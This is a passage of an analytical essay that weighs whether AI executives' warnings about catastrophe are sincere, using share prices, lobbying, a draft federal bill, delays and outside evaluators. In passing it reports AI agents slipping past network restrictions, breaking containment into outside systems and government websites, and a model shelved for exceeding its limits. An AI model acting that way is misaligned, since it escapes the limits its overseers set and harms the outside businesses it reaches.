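The events of 30 November show why it is hard to tell whether warnings pay. On that day Amodei published the second part of his essay and said Anthropic had delayed its next model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 per cent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026), and the Nasdaq gained 1.45 per cent. If Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, with no drift, the expected gain would be 2.9 per cent and the abnormal return about 13 percentage points. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) lists a German news agency headline that mentioned both the rise and a delay of at least six weeks to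 an AI model.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that pacing pays, or even that investors don't mind it. The shares had gained almost 11 per cent in the previous session, when there was no essay. On 30 November analysts at the investment bank Baird also began covering the company, advised clients to buy and set a price target of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. A supporter of the hype charge might cite their remark that Anthropic embodied "the boldest dreams and deepest fears", but they based their forecast on strong demand for AI in 2027. The shares had traded for only six days before the essay, far too few to estimate β.

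The September essay is even harder to study. It appeared on a Saturday, when markets were closed, and Anthropic had no listed shares. A researcher could look at the share prices of Amazon and Google, which both owned part of Anthropic, but they are so large that a change in Anthropic's value might barely affect theirs. Altman's remarks about OpenAI's listing and his support for pacing came out the same weekend, so Monday's prices would have reflected those too.

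A convincing study would need many warnings from several companies, the exact time of each, and a way to exclude those that coincided with a new model or financial results. It should also compare how different companies' share prices moved, because the hype and capture charges predict different patterns.

| Main effect of the warning | Company that gives it | Other large developers | Small developers |
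|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises its own product | Up | Flat or down | Flat or down |
| Advertises AI in general | Up | Up | Up |
| Makes rules that shut out small firms more likely | Up | Up | Down |
| Makes costly rules or public hostility more likely | Down | Down | Down, unless the rules exempt them |

Most small developers are private, so the last column would depend on funding rounds, which happen perhaps once a year. Even a good study would measure only what investors expected. To learn whether warnings attract customers, a researcher would need Anthropic's sales records, preferably with each customer's reason for signing.

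### Softer words about jobs

Changes in a company's warnings can also show how much it thinks they hurt its business. Jason Ma noted that Amodei and Altman had both softened their warnings about jobs before their companies' planned listings.

In May 2025, Amodei forecast the loss of half of entry-level office jobs and told Axios that unemployment might reach 10 to 20 per cent. In his June 2026 essay, published the month Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, he called significant and lasting job loss "a decent possibility". He wrote that Anthropic helps customers find ways to do more with the staff they have, and predicted that AI would let one person build a billion-dollar company.

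He kept the warning, changing its emphasis more than its forecast. In the same essay he wrote that governments might need to support the incomes of a significant fraction of workers long-term, perhaps by taxing AI companies. He also described a future of very fast growth and very high inequality that might be hard to escape. Altman had been blunt as well, telling a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI would leave customer-support jobs "totally, totally gone".

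The change is hard to explain if executives warn people in order to sell software, because they should then have kept the warning about jobs longest. Telling a company's finance director that AI can do half the work of junior staff is a better sales pitch than telling him it might kill people, because he can see the saving on wages. Executives softened the warning about jobs, which suggests they thought it was doing more harm than good, probably with voters, workers and politicians.

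This supports the claim that warnings can hurt the business. But if the two men still believed a warning and toned it down because it was hurting the business, they were less committed to the duty to be honest than Amodei told Axios he was. They may instead have changed their minds. The first year of Amodei's one-to-five-year forecast passed without mass unemployment, and a careful forecaster should take that into account.

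Meanwhile Amodei's warnings about catastrophe grew stronger. If he is sincere, the new evidence from the Hugging Face attack is enough to explain this. A cynic would say that a company about to sell shares risks less by warning of extinction than by warning of unemployment, because investors have no reason to pay less for a share over a disaster that would destroy all their other investments too.

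The executives' future statements about jobs may help decide between these explanations. If Amodei returns to his blunter language now that Anthropic has its money, without any change in the evidence on employment, he probably softened it because of the share sale. Altman still has a listing ahead of him.

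## Lobbying, delays and forgone revenue as tests of sincerity

Companies' private requests to legislators, and what they give up when caution costs money, are better evidence than share prices of whether executives mean their warnings.

### Lobbying up to 2025

In May 2023, about a week after he asked the Senate to regulate AI, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. The next month, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed a paper the company had sent European officials in September 2022. Legislators were then considering wording that could have classed general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", which brings the Act's heaviest duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself, although people could use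 it in high-risk ways. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left that wording out and gave makers of large models lighter duties.

Altman could answer that he wanted licences for models far more capable than GPT-3. Still, OpenAI was asking for lighter rules on the product it was selling and heavier ones on products that didn't exist yet. This casts doubt on the sincerity of his call for regulation, but it also weakens the capture charge, because a company hoping to burden small competitors would have welcomed the stricter classification.

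OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about California's SB 1047 on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill, saying that it could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that a bill was under consideration.

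Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic wasn't certain. A month earlier the company had asked for substantial cuts. It wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after a disaster instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and to drop a planned new agency. Legislators made several of these changes. Anthropic therefore helped weaken the bill before giving it qualified support. A worried company with honest objections might have done this, but so might one that wanted credit for supporting a weaker law. Anthropic was still more supportive than OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all opposed the bill.

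Anthropic backed SB 53 outright the following year. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already accepted similar European or federal commitments. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* mentions reports that OpenAI also pressured the law's supporters with legal threats. In the best-known case, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small non-profit Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with an OpenAI subpoena for his private messages, including those with Californian legislators. Kwon answered that OpenAI was trying to learn whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. That would explain a question about funding from Musk better than a request for messages with legislators.

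Researchers have studied this kind of influence mostly by asking people about it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might cause it. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting (steering what policymakers talk about) as a channel of influence, thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named the control of information.

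A study of this size records informed opinion and can't show how often capture happens. But its main result fits poorly with David Sacks's argument, because the experts worried far more about companies escaping rules than about companies imposing them on startups. Agenda-setting is also the form of influence that the distraction charge describes.

Lobbying records are firmer evidence, but they omit the most important detail, which is whether a company wanted a bill made stricter or weaker. Federal law makes companies disclose how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not their position on those bills. OpenSecrets, which compiles these filings, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year before. OpenAI's federal spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million, while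 Meta spent about $26 million across all issues. Letters and leaked drafts are more useful because they can show what position a company took.

### Election money

Election spending shows where a donor stands on AI regulation. Leading the Future, the pro-AI political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It supports a single, light-touch national standard, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards.

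Meta put $65 million into its own political groups. It then quietly took back $25 million during the midterm campaign, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that thezvi quotes.

Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's, but the donation makes Altman's support for pacing harder to believe, because one of the company's leaders was helping to pay for campaigns against people who write safety laws. Altman could reply that he doesn't control his colleagues' donations, and he could also say publicly that he disagrees with this one.

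Anthropic's $20 million gift was less than half a day's sales for the company, whose revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion. The larger sacrifice was political, because Anthropic was already in conflict with the White House and was now funding opponents of a group close to it. Critics who believe the capture charge will say that Anthropic was buying the rules it wanted. That would require the rules to favour Anthropic, and the best place to check is the bill the company wrote itself.

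### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce Department officials would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a model independently. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) adds that the department would have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work.

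The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the state laws Anthropic had supported.

Parts of the draft bill would suit Anthropic very well. In June the US government forced the company to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks, and under the draft it would have to go through a judge to do so again. It is uncertain how much protection this would give, because Anthropic's Anthony Cimino says the bill leaves national security powers and export controls in place.

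Legal experts disagreed about Anthropic's draft bill. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper recommending that regulators cover large developers instead of particular models, called it "astonishingly bad", according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. He also gave an innocent explanation for the high bar on blocking models. Someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. These powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, and Anthropic had reason to think it was one.

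That explanation covers the emergency powers but not the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, had already proposed trading state laws for federal rules. Their discussion draft, published in June, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, licensed auditors would audit large developers every six months, and developers would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic's draft proposed stronger preemption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that developers could write and relax their own safety standards, though it praised the access the draft gave evaluators.

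Cimino conceded some of this in his reply on 18 October. He said the blocking standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds, which Anthropic had copied from Californian law. He pointed to two additions prompted by the summer's incidents. A court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and developers would have to report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems.

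thezvi objected that the attack on Hugging Face would have triggered nothing, since it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. If Cimino described the draft accurately, the attack would have triggered a report, but the government still couldn't have blocked the model.

Anthropic's statements on preemption form a fairly consistent series with one exception.

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
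| June 2025 | Amodei publicly opposes a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that came with no federal standard |
| June 2026 | "Absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate" |
| October 2026, draft bill | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| October 2026, Cimino's reply | Preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and Anthropic will revise the wording |
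| November 2026 | Amodei wants a federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas |

Cimino said the exception was there because some members of Congress won't pass an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere, so a bill has to address them. Legislation usually involves such compromises, but a company that opens with a concession has less to trade later, and thezvi thought it was a very bad sign that Anthropic would start with such terms.

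Amodei also answered the complaint about liability in his November essay. He wrote that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and Cimino says the October draft also preserved state liability law. This contradicts Sacks's claim that Amodei wants an approval process to replace product liability.

Bullock liked Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. In a post reprinted by Common Dreams, he said the company had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", which did none of the sensible things Amodei described, and he found it implausible that Anthropic had written it that way by accident. He must have meant bills on frontier safety, because the same essay asks Congress to pass three bills on chip exports. He was much harsher than he had been six weeks earlier, when he found the draft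 pretty reasonable. He proposed a good test, though: somebody should write the strong bill Amodei describes, and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it. Bullock predicts that the company will oppose it, but Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities.

### What the companies gave up

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to follow its mission. The table lists the main Anthropic and OpenAI cases that outsiders can examine.

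| Act | Reported size | Who confirmed it | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops selling to Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Anthropic only | Fear of copying, goodwill in Washington |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | Anthropic only, for the dates and the loss | Unfinished safeguards, publicity |
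| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Two weeks for some training, longer for some models | OpenAI only | Lawsuits, a need to repair its test systems |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | One planned release | Press reports | A product that customers couldn't rely on |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Anthropic, partly in a prospectus | Protecting its main asset from thieves |

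Anthropic already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could buy Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. A new rule excluded any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it was based. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 per cent of that.

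If the estimate is right, that is a real sacrifice for a growing company. It is better evidence about Amodei's opinion of the Chinese government than about his fear of losing control of AI. Cutting off these customers also made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers. A month later, Amodei used the decision politically, emphasising in his defence of Anthropic against Sacks that it doesn't do business with Chinese state-linked companies.

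The Mythos delay is harder to measure because outsiders still can't tell when the model was ready for release. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches post by a software developer, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter covered by its prospectus came from models less than six months old. Customers evidently move to the newest model quickly, so a developer that releases a model late loses sales it may not recover. But Anthropic's rapid growth that spring hides any sales it lost by holding back Mythos.

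OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. In August it said it had stopped for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it had better safeguards. Days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it.

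OpenAI's pause is weak evidence of sincerity, because almost any company would have done something similar after its software attacked another business. If, to use invented figures, 80 per cent of sincere companies and 60 per cent of insincere ones would pause in this situation, seeing the pause would raise a reader's confidence in OpenAI's sincerity from 50 per cent to only about 57. OpenAI was also under considerable legal pressure. By mid-October, thezvi reports, eight states were suing it and wanted a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. The pause gave OpenAI a public defence as well. When the Associated Press asked what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the pause, according to ABC News.

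Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a costlier decision, since OpenAI had planned a launch and faced strong competition from Anthropic. But customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so ordinary quality control would have led to the same result. The loss may also have been temporary, since thezvi was already waiting for a 6.2 version by late October.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

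Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He said no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. He called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

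Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion allows a rough estimate of the cost. Six weeks at that rate is about $7.8 billion. If the next model would have raised sales by 10 per cent, a six-week delay would cost almost $800 million in revenue, and if by 30 per cent, about $2.3 billion. These percentages are guesses. The true figure could be lower because Anthropic can use chips reserved for pretraining to serve paying customers in the meantime, and engineers may make up some of the time later.

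The delay is better confirmed than the other cases because Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus it made public on 26 October. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued, so even the Tech Trenches post, which considers the warnings nothing new, accepts that the schedule changed in some way. But the post points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin.

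Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Five weeks later, Amodei gave both the security of the weights and alignment as reasons for the delay. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but any company would guard its most valuable property, whether or not it believed AI could cause human extinction.

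The alignment work is therefore better evidence of his sincerity. Infocom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the second group alone is about 2 per cent of its staff. Unlike a press release, these moves take good engineers, who are scarce, away from product work.

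Because of the earlier disclosure, investors had known about the delay for five weeks when Anthropic's share price jumped on 30 November, so the jump can't show how they reacted to learning of it. Tech Trenches also reports that the index company MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

Anthropic kept releasing models throughout. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. Tech Trenches complains that everything that would bring in money that quarter arrived on time. The releases don't contradict Amodei's proposal, which allows for new models if safety keeps up, but they do show that his company had not slowed its sales.

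Its research had not slowed either. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 77 per cent more progress in a year than at the earlier pace. In practice, work on existing models continues during the delay, so the slowdown is even smaller.

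### The pause pledge and the 14-day wait

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The pledge was part of its responsible scaling policy, which Amodei held up in 2025 as his main example of a "race to the top". Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported at the time. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that stopping while others raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

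The most damaging fact in the record for Anthropic is probably that it withdrew its promise to pause as dangerous models got closer, which is when such a promise becomes harder to keep. The reason it gave was a commercial race that everyone could foresee in 2023.

Anthropic changed the pledge in public and accepted the criticism, which counts somewhat in its favor. An insincere company could more easily have kept the pledge and declared its safeguards adequate each time. Kaplan's argument is also reasonable if less careful developers would otherwise take the lead, and it matches Amodei's later preference for a law that binds everyone. But the original pledge can no longer count as a costly signal of sincerity. Amodei said in November that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but that is only a statement, and the company itself would judge whether the condition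 was met.

Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the six-week delay. In June, it says, Anthropic promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. The November delay doesn't depend on rivals, which is an improvement, but it ends when Anthropic is satisfied.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. He can defend Anthropic's shorter wait, since his competitors aren't waiting. However, Anthropic gives up very little by waiting two weeks, because it can still use older models for the same research and the new one for safety, security and alignment work. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety, security or alignment work, and much research on making models follow instructions also makes them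 more useful.

thezvi raises a related problem with Anthropic's written commitments. To comply with SB 53, the company published a separate compliance framework alongside its responsible scaling policy, so it has one document for the law and another "for real". If the two differ, a regulator can hold Anthropic only to the first.

### Evaluators and their ties to Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are supposed to remove this reliance on the company's word. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow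 redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

Six desks cost Anthropic almost nothing. The main drawback is the risk that an outsider will leak a trade secret or publish something embarrassing, which the company plainly took seriously. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. thezvi welcomed the arrangement but thought the promise of employee-like access had not been fully kept.

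Critics say METR is too close to Anthropic for any of this to matter. Some of their claims are correct and some aren't.

The most popular version came from a post by the Substack writer Kevin Bass, which drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic support foundations that fund METR, which then gives Anthropic favourable reviews. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it hadn't checked it. Moskovitz confirms that his Anthropic shares are in a foundation and that he doesn't benefit from them personally. *Forbes* put the holding at up to 0.8 per cent of the company, worth more than $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation.

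The link between those shares and METR is weaker. The head of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says the shares didn't go to his organisation, and Anthropic doesn't appear in the latest tax filing of Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's supporters, along with groups linked to effective altruism. METR raised $71 million in six months, so it doesn't appear to depend on a single donor. A donor whose foundation owns Anthropic shares still has a conflict of interest, whichever account the money came from.

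METR says that donations fund its work and that AI companies give it free access to their models, but that it takes no money from the companies or their executives. Infobae reports that it also refuses donations from the companies' employees. But Beth Barnes, who runs METR, wrote in a fundraising post that it was open to gifts from AI company employees, within limits and excluding senior decision-makers. Either METR has tightened its rule or one of these accounts is wrong. Barnes also admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free model access and employee gifts as examples.

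The claim about personal ties is true by METR's own account. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Switching to another evaluator may not solve this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same names and funders across many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Page Hedley, the lawyer Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017, heads one of them, Guidelight.

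The allegation of favourable reviews is the easiest to check, because METR publishes its reviews. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) issued this verdict in May, with an updated version that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, and described its methods in an appendix. METR didn't conclude that the risk was high. But if it had been doing Anthropic a favour, it would be unlikely to have published that criticism six months before the company sold its shares.

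Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Some have misread this as a $1 billion payment from Anthropic to Accenture. The figure doesn't show what an evaluation costs or how much Accenture earns from this one.

Accenture is nonetheless the less independent of the two evaluators. Anthropic funds its work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they inspect. Accenture makes money when its clients adopt Claude,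 the product it is supposed to examine. It had formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, an objection that would apply even to evaluators with no ties at all. Anthropic can end METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Ending access in response to criticism would look terrible, but only a law could prevent it.

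## Whom the replies have persuaded

Many Americans seem to think AI is dangerous without trusting the executives who say so. Evidence that people fear AI therefore doesn't show that they trust Dario Amodei or Sam Altman. Others accept that an executive is sincere but think he is wrong or dislike the rules he proposes.

### Officials

Donald Trump rejects both the warning and the people who give it. After Amodei published his September essay on pacing, Trump called fears that AI could destroy the world a "hoax", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). He also dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He argued that slowing down would help China and his political opponents. Jensen Huang of Nvidia agreed with him over the phone in front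 of a conference audience.

Trump's administration has still taken some precautions. According to Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, Anthropic says it is working with the Super Intelligence Force, whose head Trump named in October, on a way to report incidents involving its models. The administration may want such reports even if it doesn't expect human extinction.

Vice President JD Vance's view is less clear. The TechRadar headline *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* fairly describes what Amodei and Altman have asked for, but it doesn't explain why. An official who believed them might hurry to regulate, while one who suspected regulatory capture would treat the begging as a reason to refuse.

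On 24 October Axios reported that members of Congress and White House advisers had grown tired of AI companies' leaders. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's account of the report says they consider the executives a huge political liability and want them to do and say less. According to NDTV's Hindi account, even officials who favour AI want its founders to behave like the heads of other big industries and quietly build safe products. They complained that talk of digital consciousness and global catastrophe was turning an already difficult debate about regulation into a moral panic.

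Lawmakers from both parties complained, but about different things. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the executives were explaining AI's benefits badly and were unusually out of touch with ordinary Americans. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to object to comments that he thought would cause panic. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said the public couldn't rely on billionaires to make the decisions that keep it safe.

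Khanna takes the danger seriously. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that in September he asked the secretary of state to seek a binding treaty with China and international inspections. He objects to letting executives decide how to respond to the danger. Moreno objects to the effect of Amodei's words, and his objection would apply even if Amodei believed all of them.

Officials also distrusted the timing of the companies' announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI often released news on Friday nights and published blog posts at weekends. NDTV says regulators wondered whether this was a strategy to manage bad impressions before the companies sold shares, or the work of teams that didn't understand Washington. Critics also accused Anthropic of telling the government late about an incident in which its models got into government websites. The company denies this, saying it informed the White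 House and the relevant agencies as soon as it had finished its internal checks. The dispute matters because Anthropic asks officials to trust it partly for being open about problems.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry doesn't suggest much trust in the companies either. Kommersant links it to the potential dangers of their products, but investigators can take those dangers seriously and still suspect the people who sell the products. On 5 October, the New York City Council took evidence on AI risk from people at the laboratories and from employees who had recently left.

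Incidents seem to influence legislators more than essays do. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September because its agents had hacked another company, which he could establish without deciding whether Altman was honest.

Many Democrats want to go further than Amodei. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Common Dreams quotes Casar's response to Amodei's essay at the end of November: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar takes the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does but rejects his proposal. Democrats did well in the November midterm elections,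 but Trump could veto the bill, so it may be a better guide to the party's plans for the next presidential election than to next year's law.

The passage of California's SB 53 doesn't show that legislators believed the AI companies that backed it. They may have voted for it because it required little of most companies, or because their constituents wanted some kind of law. Some may have wanted its whistleblower protections because they distrusted AI companies. The absence of a federal law doesn't show that Congress disbelieved the companies either, because Congress has also failed to agree on privacy and social media, as Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) points out.

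### Commentators

Scott Alexander accepts the executives' defence almost completely. In October he wrote that many debates about AI are hard to resolve but this one isn't, and that the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false". His conclusion about capture goes beyond his evidence, because an old and sincere fear doesn't determine which companies a particular bill would burden. He had also worried about AI for more than a decade, so his agreement isn't evidence that the replies can persuade sceptics.

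People can think Amodei is consistent and still not want what he proposes. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, wrote that Amodei's November principles align with his reasons for founding Anthropic, which included reducing the risk from other companies' models as well as its own. But according to the summary above her post, the proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

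Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, gave a reason for such skepticism that doesn't depend on Amodei's character. He supports independent evaluation of AI models but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar argument more mildly. He supported outside audits and wanted practical ways to turn the idea into "more than just talk", but said a handful of entities mustn't control the process.

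Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees with much of what Amodei asks for, including independent audits of risk assessments and a federal law that leaves lawsuits and most state rules alone. But he calls Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He thinks the company's "race to the top" encourages others both to copy its good practices and to build superintelligence faster, which does more harm than good if the practices aren't good enough. He says the November essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or why Amodei would notice in time if it couldn't.

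Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a pause that included them would remove that objection. If he still said no, his critics would know that his reasons were AI's benefits and his confidence in building it safely, and they could argue with him about those.

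Most of the experts Common Dreams consulted thought Amodei's plan was too weak, although the site noted that it was more detailed and set clearer limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Andrew Yoon of CivAI said the proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and would still let the industry get dangerously close to AI that fully improves itself. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argued that approving models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later. If they are right, Anthropic's tests would give false comfort even if the company is sincere.

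Charlie Bullock praised the essay but said Anthropic now "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He thinks its lobbying record fits a company that wants to reach self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible. He would start to see Anthropic as "a basically good actor again" if it put serious resources behind a strong federal bill. The word "again" suggests that the company has lost a sympathetic expert. Its conduct seems to be the reason, since he says it has always been good at saying sensible things.

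The replies have not persuaded David Sacks. "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic," he wrote in a post quoted in Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. He added that companies could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it, and that making their preferred rules a condition would look like blackmail. Hardly anyone with a large shareholding could show purely altruistic motives, and someone with mixed motives can still be right about a danger.

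Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" that could serve both safety and business. But he warned that coordination might lead to fragmented regulation, higher compliance costs and an advantage for open-source AI. If open-source AI did gain, pacing would backfire on any company that used it to hold back open models.

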